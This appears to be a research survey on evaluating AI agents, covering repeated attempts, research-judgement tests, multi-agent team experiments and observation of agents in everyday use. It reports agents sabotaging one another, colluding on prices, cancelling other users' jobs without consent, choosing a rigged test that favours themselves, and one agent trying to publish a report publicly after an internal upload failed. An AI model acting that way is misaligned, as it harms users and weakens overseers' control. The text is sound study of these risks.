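AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. This would explain why they barely helped on HealthBench, where a model cannot test its medical advice.

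### A hundred tries at 2%

Testers can also use a larger computing budget to give an agent more attempts. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a computer system each time it tries. The chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. A tester who allowed only one try would have a 98% chance of recording a failure.

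Making many attempts helps only if someone can recognise success. An attacker can tell when one attempt in 100 has worked and ignore the other 99. But if the travel assistant produces 100 itineraries and only two are good, someone has to find those two, because the chance of picking a good one at random is still 2%. Models do not always select their best answer either. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

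Real tries are also less independent than the calculation assumes, partly because tasks differ, as METR found in repeated runs. If the agent has a 4% chance on half of all systems and no chance on the other half, the average is still 2%, but with 100 tries at each system it would break into only about 49% of them instead of 87%.

Models also tend to come back to the same ideas. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit as many answers as they liked, and stopped a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended this way. These models could see their earlier answers, but starting afresh did not always help much. When the researchers split one run's tokens among ten separate runs and counted a success if any of them succeeded, the success rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose only from 67.3%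 to 70.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam it rose from 41.7% to 60.6%.

A failed attempt can also change the conditions for the next one. A bank may block a card after several refused payments, and a network's defenders may notice the third attempt to get in. Tests that reset everything after each attempt don't measure this effect.

Dependence between tries can also help, if the agent learns from its failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers within a run added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right. An agent that learns from each failed attack could therefore exceed the 87% calculated for 100 independent tries, while one that keeps repeating its first idea could fall far below it. To find out which happens, testers have to run the repeated tries instead of calculating the result from one.

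### Testing judgement apart from execution

When an agent fails at a research project, it may have chosen the wrong experiments or carried out the right ones badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates these two causes by using the same agent to carry out every experiment. The model under test, called the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. A separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code and reports back.

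The Researcher works on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. It can use up to 40 hours of computing time per task on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, to play the Researcher with the same Coder and limits. They used the best human attempt as the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

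Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. To check whether dividing the work understated the models' ability, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 as a Researcher, so they found no sign of this.

The trend depends heavily on the measure used. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of models' final results relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. These rates can differ because the last hours of a project often bring only small improvements, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

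TasteVal's tasks are easier than real research in one important way, because the Researcher can see a reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. The human experts had also worked with the scores visible, so the comparison put the model at a disadvantage.

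TasteVal also does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. But *TASTE* judged answers against researchers' opinions, whereas TasteVal judged them by how well the experiments worked. The two results are consistent with a model that is good at choosing the next experiment but poor at choosing a project, though the different standards could also explain them.

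Measuring judgement separately from execution helps with prediction because execution can improve without a new Researcher. A model that already chooses good experiments may do better research as soon as someone gives it a faster or more reliable coding agent, which is in effect a new tool.

### Tools built after release

All these experiments used existing tools and scaffolds. A developer that tests a model before release cannot include a tool that somebody will build six months later, and many people can build such tools. Davidson and colleagues point out that only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but that teaching a model to use a new tool typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used for its original training. Some tools need no training, only a scaffold that connects them to the model.

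A safety buffer means applying safeguards at a lower level of ability than the one judged dangerous. Developers can use past experiments to decide how large the buffer should be. If changes to tools and scaffold have raised scores by as much as 28 points, for example, a 5-point buffer is too small. But those experiments measured the gains from earlier tools on earlier models, so even 28 points may not be enough for the next tool.

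A developer can test its model again when an important new tool appears. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can then restrict access if necessary, but it cannot take back a model after publishing the weights, the numbers needed to run it.

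## Controlled experiments on groups of agents

Researchers can also keep the model and its tools the same and change how many agents work on a task and how they communicate. The measured benefit of a group depends on what it is compared with. Suppose one agent books a complicated trip correctly 30% of the time, and a group of five does so 70% of the time. The group's success rate is more than twice that of a single agent. But if five agents worked separately and their attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so communicating may have made the agents worse. One agent with five times the computing budget might do better than either group. Experiments on groups disagree partly because researchers choose different comparisons.

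### Teams that beat separate agents

The clearest evidence that a group can do more than its members comes from simple video games. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players get no instructions and must work out the rules, goal and controls of each game, then clear six to ten levels. Each team had three or five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 working at the same time, with shared files and no leader. Every agent had to claim a different approach, post its results to a common log, and adopt another agent's approach only after seeing that it clearly worked better.

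Teams of three solved 4.6% of the games, while the best of three separate agents solved 1.4%. With five agents, the figures were 8.0% and 2.2%. It took 13 separate agents to match a team of three, or about four per team member, and 33 to match a team of five, or between six and seven per member.

These multiples are uncertain because all the successes came from four of the 25 games, and on two of those only one of 64 separate agents succeeded. If the one successful agent on each of those two games had failed, even all 64 together could not have matched the team of five. If two agents had succeeded on each, about 21 would have been enough to match the team.

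The game LP85 is better evidence. None of the 64 separate agents solved it, but teams of five did so in 65% of trials. A separate agent's true success rate could plausibly be as high as 4.6%, since 64 failures in a row would still happen occasionally at that rate. Even then, at least one of five separate agents would solve the game only about 21% of the time, far less often than the teams did.

The advantage depended on computing power. Separate agents led until each had used about 400,000 output tokens, because team members put effort into coordination before it improved their results. Park and colleagues also varied the number of moves allowed in two games. A team of five did worse than a single agent when its members had to share one agent's normal allowance, but better than a single agent given a whole team's allowance.

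Clear feedback also mattered. An agent playing a game can detect when it has cleared a level, so the others can identify which discoveries are worth copying. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where agents often cannot determine which partial solution is best, a team of two did better than one attempt but no better than two separate attempts.

Agents built on one another's work in a packing puzzle, where the task was to write a program that fits irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed putting each tile where it would touch the most others, but its program was too slow for the idea to help. Another agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, made it faster and tried every way of turning each tile. A third also counted contact with the walls. Their final score was 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best agent working separately and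 0.894 for the best earlier result. The team's score was the best of 20 runs and the separate agents' score was the best of 60, so neither measures typical performance.

### A formula for predicting when teams help

Park and colleagues mostly gave every team member a full budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared teams with single agents that had the same total budget. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: agents whose separate answers were simply joined together, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and agents that had both a coordinator and some direct contact with each other. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and setup.

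The table gives the average score of a single agent and the change in that score for the worst and best kinds of team. The changes are relative, so a rise of 81% from a score of 35% gives about 63%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | −19% | +2% |
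| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 57% | −70% | −39% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | −11% | +6% |

The average change across all the benchmarks and teams was −0.3%. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and made the object. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe and another checked supplies that everyone could already see, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

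Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula with 20 parameters to predict a system's score. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the score of a single agent, and measurements of how the team coordinates, such as how many messages it sends. In simplified form, the part that concerns team size is

effect of adding agents ∝ 0.040 − 0.236*P*

Here *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when *P* is about 0.17, or a score of about 45%. The formula therefore predicts that extra agents help when a single agent scores below that level and do harm when it scores above it.

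The table fits this rule fairly well if a company always picks the best kind of team. The best team beat a single agent on all three benchmarks below 45%, though only narrowly on Terminal-Bench. It lost on two of the three benchmarks above 45%. But a company that followed the rule and picked the wrong kind of team for web research would have lost a third of its performance.

The formula explained only about 37% of the variation in scores on combinations that Kim and colleagues had held back from the fitting, or 41% with a better measure of the models' ability. A simpler formula, using only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%, so the measurements of coordination added very little to the prediction of scores. The full formula was better at choosing between the five arrangements, picking the best one in 87% of held-back cases, compared with 54% for a formula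 based on ability alone.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) raises two further doubts about the 45% threshold. The −0.236 in the formula is no longer statistically significant after a correction for related results, and Kim and colleagues themselves present the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal law. They also tested the rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases. But each case had only 20 tasks, and they compared the single agent with the best of four teams, which makes teams look better than they are because the scores are noisy.

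Neither study gives a general answer on team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. This result is about token use, so the best team size for quality could be different.

### Finding software flaws and building a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models, including some with larger groups. In one, 45 agents searched for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all had the same instructions and could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid.

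With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. The usual method, in which separate agents each search an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and the separate agents used about 310,000. But roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the core code that the separate agents were told to search. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

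The experiment changed two things at once by letting the group communicate and choose where to look. The freedom to choose where to look may explain much of the group's lead, but communication may have helped too, since the group built its own tools and some agents specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which is a good reason to use both methods. The model also mattered a great deal, as a group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

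Agents writing one program have to deal with one another's mistakes, unlike agents looking for flaws. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Some groups could organise themselves as they liked, some were told which teams to form, and some had a chief executive that assigned the work. The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing screens and events that moved at the wrong speed for people.

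The models nevertheless coordinated in very different ways. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but most never became part of the game because they conflicted with other changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 often worked on shared files and still got its changes accepted. Mythos Preview belonged to a more powerful class than Sonnet 5, the newest of these models, so general ability did not determine how well agents worked together.

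### When every agent makes the same choice

Copies of one model often do the same thing in the same situation, where people would usually do different things. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave the same name to their branch (a separate line of work on the code). When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several in different runs chose the same title. When it asked a group of agents to make something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, although they could have discussed who would do what.

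Identical choices are harmless when agents are titling stories, but they cause problems when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each agent sent up to 30 requests a second, which might have worked if it had been alone. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

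*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of similarity. Nine agents had to choose between services, and with perfect coordination they could have completed eight jobs. If they had all chosen at random with the same odds, the most they could have averaged was 7.4. The researchers gave each agent a number, either the same for the whole group or different for each member. Both conditions used the same prompts and numbers overall, but grouped them differently. Groups whose members had different numbers wasted less capacity.

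In two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, even though the groups' results differed markedly. A tester who recorded only individual choices would have seen almost no difference. Testing checkers individually would likewise miss the effect of their shared blind spots on the group's results.

Similarity can also help agents cooperate when people would rather they competed. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for an item, charge 16 and share 120 customers. Each earns 240 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 15 takes every customer and earns 600, which is 360 more. But if the others then sell at cost, it loses 240 in every later round, so the extra 360 is gone within two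 rounds. Sellers that expect this response have a reason to keep prices high.

Each agent's only instruction was to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any channel used the public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion on their own, because fierce competition also drives sellers to the same price. However, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that sellers without a channel could settle on prices that stayed high. Warning the agents not to collude often failed to stop them.

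If hotels' agents behaved this way, the travel company's customers would pay more.

### Facts that only one agent knows

A group may have all the information it needs and still make the wrong decision. Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats. All four know the same three good things about flat A, and each knows a different good thing about flat B. Each agent sees three points for A and one for B, but together they have three for A and four for B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

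Anthropic gave groups of four agents 400 such problems per model, about hiring, investing and buying property. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A group succeeded only if at least three members voted for the better option, which would happen 31% of the time if they voted by tossing coins. Most models' discussions were therefore little or no better than chance. Agents either kept their unique fact to themselves or gave up on it once the others seemed to agree.

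Huang and colleagues similarly found that agents tended to move towards the majority view, even when the moderator of a discussion began with the opposite view. Agents also abandoned a plan that met the required standards when another agent, introduced as an authority, preferred a different one.

Telling agents to listen more is risky because some information is false. In another experiment, Anthropic had one agent make decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could have worked this out by comparing reports. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Telling agents to be more trusting would help with hidden profiles but make the lying scout more effective, and telling them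 to be more sceptical would do the reverse. Agents need to judge which sources to trust, and the newest models did this better.

### Three agents with conflicting orders

In some experiments, the agents' instructions conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, agents of every model tested came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Although nobody had told them to attack anyone, they sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, and the sabotage became more aggressive over time.

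The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. Each model was tested in 120 runs. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent shut the others out by force or the conflict did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many truces, agents apologised, removed what they had done and asked for a person to intervene.

The 98% measures only how conflicts ended. In some runs, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents first won by force, then reversed it and made peace. A company that checked only the final state would miss any damage done in between. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better and can use force sooner.

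A truce can also be bad for a user. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. The contest may have been better than fighting, but the users had not agreed to it.

### Nobody's job to check for safety

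Agents with a common goal can do something that none of them would do alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with nine-agent teams of one project manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

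The two goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of these cases meant treating at least 27 people, which cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14, so the software could catch at most half of the cases. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, so the experiment tested their propensities more than their capabilities.

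Teams put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's software than for a single agent's, which means it missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's ability nor its gap on one task reliably predicted its gap on the other.

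Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Programmers in a team kept to their own parts of the software. They were less likely to run the whole program on real data, so they found fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. Keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work can also do harm.

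In the sepsis task, single agents had an average advantage of 24 points across the models. It shrank to 4 points in a statistical comparison of runs with the same record of testing, finding problems and fixing them. This is strong evidence that the three behaviours matter, but not proof, because runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. In the news task, the behaviours explained the gap less well, and they explained it consistently only for Opus 4.7.

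Trials of remedies are more direct evidence. Many plausible ones did not work reliably:

- a group chat for the whole team;
- reviews of each programmer's work, by a colleague, a dedicated reviewer or the manager;
- the same reviews with instructions to look for safety problems;
- telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document setting out the safety requirements. The lead was one programmer who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. The manager wrote the document before dividing up the work. Together, the lead and the document brought teams close to the level of single agents in nearly every case, although Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind on the news task. Only the lead increased testing and repair, but the document probably made the programmers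 more cautious in their own parts of the system.

A similar remedy worked for teams of agents writing consulting proposals, some of them for clients with unethical aims. With Opus 4.1, appointing an independent ethics lead raised a team's ethics score above a single agent's. With some of the other models, teams scored little or no lower than a single agent even without an ethics lead.

### One agent for each user

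Each of the travel company's customers has their own assistant, and everyone else on a shared trip may have one too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this arrangement in 77 simulated scenarios with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, several users needed something in short supply, and either one agent served all of them or each user had their own agent.

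The table shows the results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another. For computing jobs and software releases, the figures are percentages of the best achievable result. For the clinic, they show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who had to move got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
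|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for computing jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group food order or booked a restaurant or a place to stay. Each time, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent acting for everyone honored the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

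The causes varied. When agents shared a computing budget, many did nothing. The proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16, so the larger groups had fewer active agents. In the clinic, agents often had the facts but did not use them. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 agents failed to book a patient with scattered information in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts. In the group bookings, agents often paid before reading their messages. The request had nearly always reached the paying agent, but the agent had seen it before paying in only 47% to 67% of cases.

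Which remedy worked depended on the problem. Adding a leader to the groups that shared a computing budget improved results at every group size, and groups of four and eight did better than the single agent when the leader was told to rank jobs by value. In the group bookings, allowing only a leader to pay made no real difference. When failed Opus 5 bookings were run again with payment blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. Without the block, 46% succeeded on a rerun, so the block accounted for about 27 percentage points.

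In the clinic, better instructions alone raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from relatives, and to finish booking before ending a call. The single agent had not received these instructions, so the comparison does not show that separate agents are better.

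Some behaviour harmed individual users but raised the group's score. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, because cancelling unimportant jobs freed up the budget. A company that measured only the total value of finished work would therefore reward the more aggressive agents. Another Claude model judged whether the other users had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against people's.

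### Results that recur and results that vary

Separate research groups and tests on several developers' models support some of these findings, including that similar agents tend to make similar choices, that agents are drawn toward the majority, and that they can set high prices without a private channel. A company should expect the same behavior in a new group of agents until tests show otherwise. Mythos 5's score on hidden profiles is a reason to keep testing, because a failure common in older models may be much rarer in newer ones.

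The evidence on diffusion of responsibility is narrower. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Paliskara and colleagues saw participation fall in larger groups of one OpenAI model too, from 82% to 25%, but agents may be idle for reasons other than leaving the work to others. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported both studies, so a test by an unconnected group would be valuable.

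Whether messages helped agents depended on the task. When Opus 5 agents shared a computing budget, they achieved 30% of the best possible result with messages and 7% without. In the clinic, they did better without messages, succeeding 81% of the time compared with about 70% with them, probably because they could still leave notes in patients' records. The value of a leader also varied. A chief executive helped little with the fantasy game, but a safety lead with a specific duty greatly improved the sepsis software.

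Even small changes to a task can affect how often agents succeed. *AgentWorld* (2026) reports results for four models on 100 tasks that required agents to collaborate, and on 100 variants of those tasks. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 52% of the originals and 24% of the variants. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 45% and 26%, so Gemini's lead disappeared. A change of task, like a change of scaffold, can alter which model ranks first, and it may also stop a remedy from working.

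### From simulated groups to mixed ones

Most of these experiments used between three and 80 agents, partly because testing groups takes a lot of computation. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 scenarios, and running each one once with Opus 5 uses about 3.4 billion tokens. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. If a disaster happened in 5% of runs, there would be a 36% chance that 20 runs would miss it. On a travel site that handled 100,000 group bookings a year, the same rate would mean 5,000 disasters a year.

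Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) reports that the company has also seen four of five classic collective failures outside experiments, in its own internal systems. The experiments cannot show how often such failures happen elsewhere, because researchers chose the goals, the shortages and, in most cases, who could communicate with whom. Except in the case of price-matching, they therefore learned little about agents that find their own ways to coordinate without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

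The simulated groups also lacked many of the consequences that keep people honest. An agent that overrode another user's request did not meet that user again, lose its reputation or face a complaint. Adding these consequences might make agents behave better, but it might also give them more reason to keep prices high, since collusion is easier among sellers that expect to deal with one another for years.

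Most of the groups consisted of copies of a single model, whereas agents on the open internet will come from many developers and have different instructions and memories. Anthropic expects these agents to behave less alike than its test agents did. That could reduce crowding, but agents from different developers may also misunderstand one another more often.

Averaging the results for uniform groups does not predict how a mixed group will behave. Opus 5 agents never cancelled another user's job, while agents from OpenAI and Alibaba did so several times per run. If all these agents shared a budget, the Opus 5 agents might lose most of it, start to retaliate, or persuade the others to stop. Tests that pair Opus 5 agents only with copies of themselves cannot show which of these would happen. The travel company could test its assistant against several rivals' agents, but it would have to repeat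 the tests whenever one of those rivals changed its model.

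## Observation of agents in everyday use

Agents in everyday use work with real users, real tools and a mix of other people and agents, which experiments lack. Watching them can reveal uses and failures that no tester anticipated. But observers do not control the conditions and usually see only part of what happens. Suppose the travel company finds that customers interrupt this year's assistant half as often as last year's. The assistant may be making fewer mistakes, customers may have stopped watching it, or the company may have attracted people who take simpler trips. Booking records alone cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment that assigned customers to the two assistants at random could.

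### Tools that people publish for agents

How agents use new tools depends first on which tools people give them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as a set of commands for controlling a browser. Stein found 73,338 candidate servers on the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery. He kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, servers that nobody had marked as a favourite, and entries that were not servers or did not clearly describe their tools.

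Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's label 81% of the time.

Stein estimated use from downloads, which he could match to 3,854 of the servers. By this measure, action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Counts of published tools give different results.

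| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |
| General-purpose (any of the above) | 14% | 45% |

Download counts, however, don't measure how often agents use a tool. A developer may install a tool and never run it, or install it once and run it a million times. An agent that starts on a fresh virtual computer each day may download the same tool each day. Stein's count also leaves out tools that run on someone else's server and the ready-made connections in chatbots such as Claude. He warns that it may mostly show what developers are trying out, not what companies rely on. Still, the growth of action tools is large enough to be good evidence of a change in what developers want agents to do.

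Software accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. On Smithery, which also records actual uses, software's share of uses was about 80%, so downloads seem to exaggerate its lead somewhat. Most action tools support work of medium importance, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast. Stein judged importance by the occupation a tool supports, using a survey in which American workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. This measure is rough because people in important jobs also do trivial tasks.

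Agents are also helping to build tools for other agents. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for traces such as a coding agent's name in the record of changes, so he missed AI-assisted servers without them. He counted any server with a single trace, so the 62% includes servers where a person did nearly all the work. If agents make tools for themselves during a task and then discard them, those tools won't appear in public collections.

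Published tools can still give early warning. An unofficial tool for using Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into Claude and eight months before OpenAI did so for ChatGPT. Stein chose this example because it supports the point, and many published tools never become popular. But a regulator that monitors collections of published tools can at least learn what people are connecting to agents. Stein tried this with the UK's financial authorities for tools that move money.

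### How closely people watch their agents

Developers see more than outsiders because their products record what happens in each session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and about a million separate tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. In Claude Code, a turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. This threshold then fell slightly while the number of users was doubling.

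The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that models could already work alone for longer than people let them, and calls the difference a deployment overhang. That is plausible, but gradual adoption of each new model would also produce a smooth curve. Comparing 45 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of roughly five hours doesn't show the size of the overhang, because the time horizon measures how long tasks take a person rather than how long the agent works.

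People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

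More interruptions per turn doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision, because some turns contain much more work than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that a prompt from a novice at the task typically led to about five actions and a prompt from an expert to about 12. If novices interrupted 5% of turns and experts 9%, novices would interrupt once per 100 actions and experts only 0.75 times. This is only an illustration, because knowing a subject is different from having used Claude Code for months, but it shows how measuring interruptions per action instead of per turn could reverse the result. The same analysis found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

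Approval is a weak form of supervision when people give it automatically. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. By August the share was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not alarming in itself, and users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them. To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

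The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August Anthropic made automated review the default for most individual and team accounts. From then on, a user who approves no commands by hand may have a strict automated reviewer or no reviewer at all, so approval rates from before and after the change do not measure the same thing.

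These records also contain some evidence about propensity. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the automated reviewer stopped it. The travel company's assistant might likewise look for a way around an airline website that blocks it, but one case cannot show how often agents do this. Claude Code also often stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it, although Anthropic does not know whether it asked at the right moments.

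Among the million tool calls from customers' agents, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to foresee. About 8,000 of all the calls (0.8%) looked irreversible. Claude made these judgements from the text around each call. It tended to report human involvement where there was none, and it could not distinguish a real financial trade from a simulated one.

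### The AI Village

Agents that work for different people already interact in ordinary products. Paliskara and colleagues mention a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add food to one group order, and Slack channels where a whole team works alongside agents from different companies. These interactions are mostly private, but outsiders can follow the AI Village, a group of agents run by the AI Digest. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes watching it day by day as it grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight. The agents are models from several developers. Each has its own computer and memory file, and they share a group chat, email and documents. They pursue a common goal, such as reducing global poverty, for one to three weeks, and sometimes choose their own.

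Many of the agents' failures began with memory. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to record in a file, and when the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. This process tends to keep conclusions but lose the doubts about them. In a later session, the agent may treat a guess as something it has already checked, and other agents may build on it.

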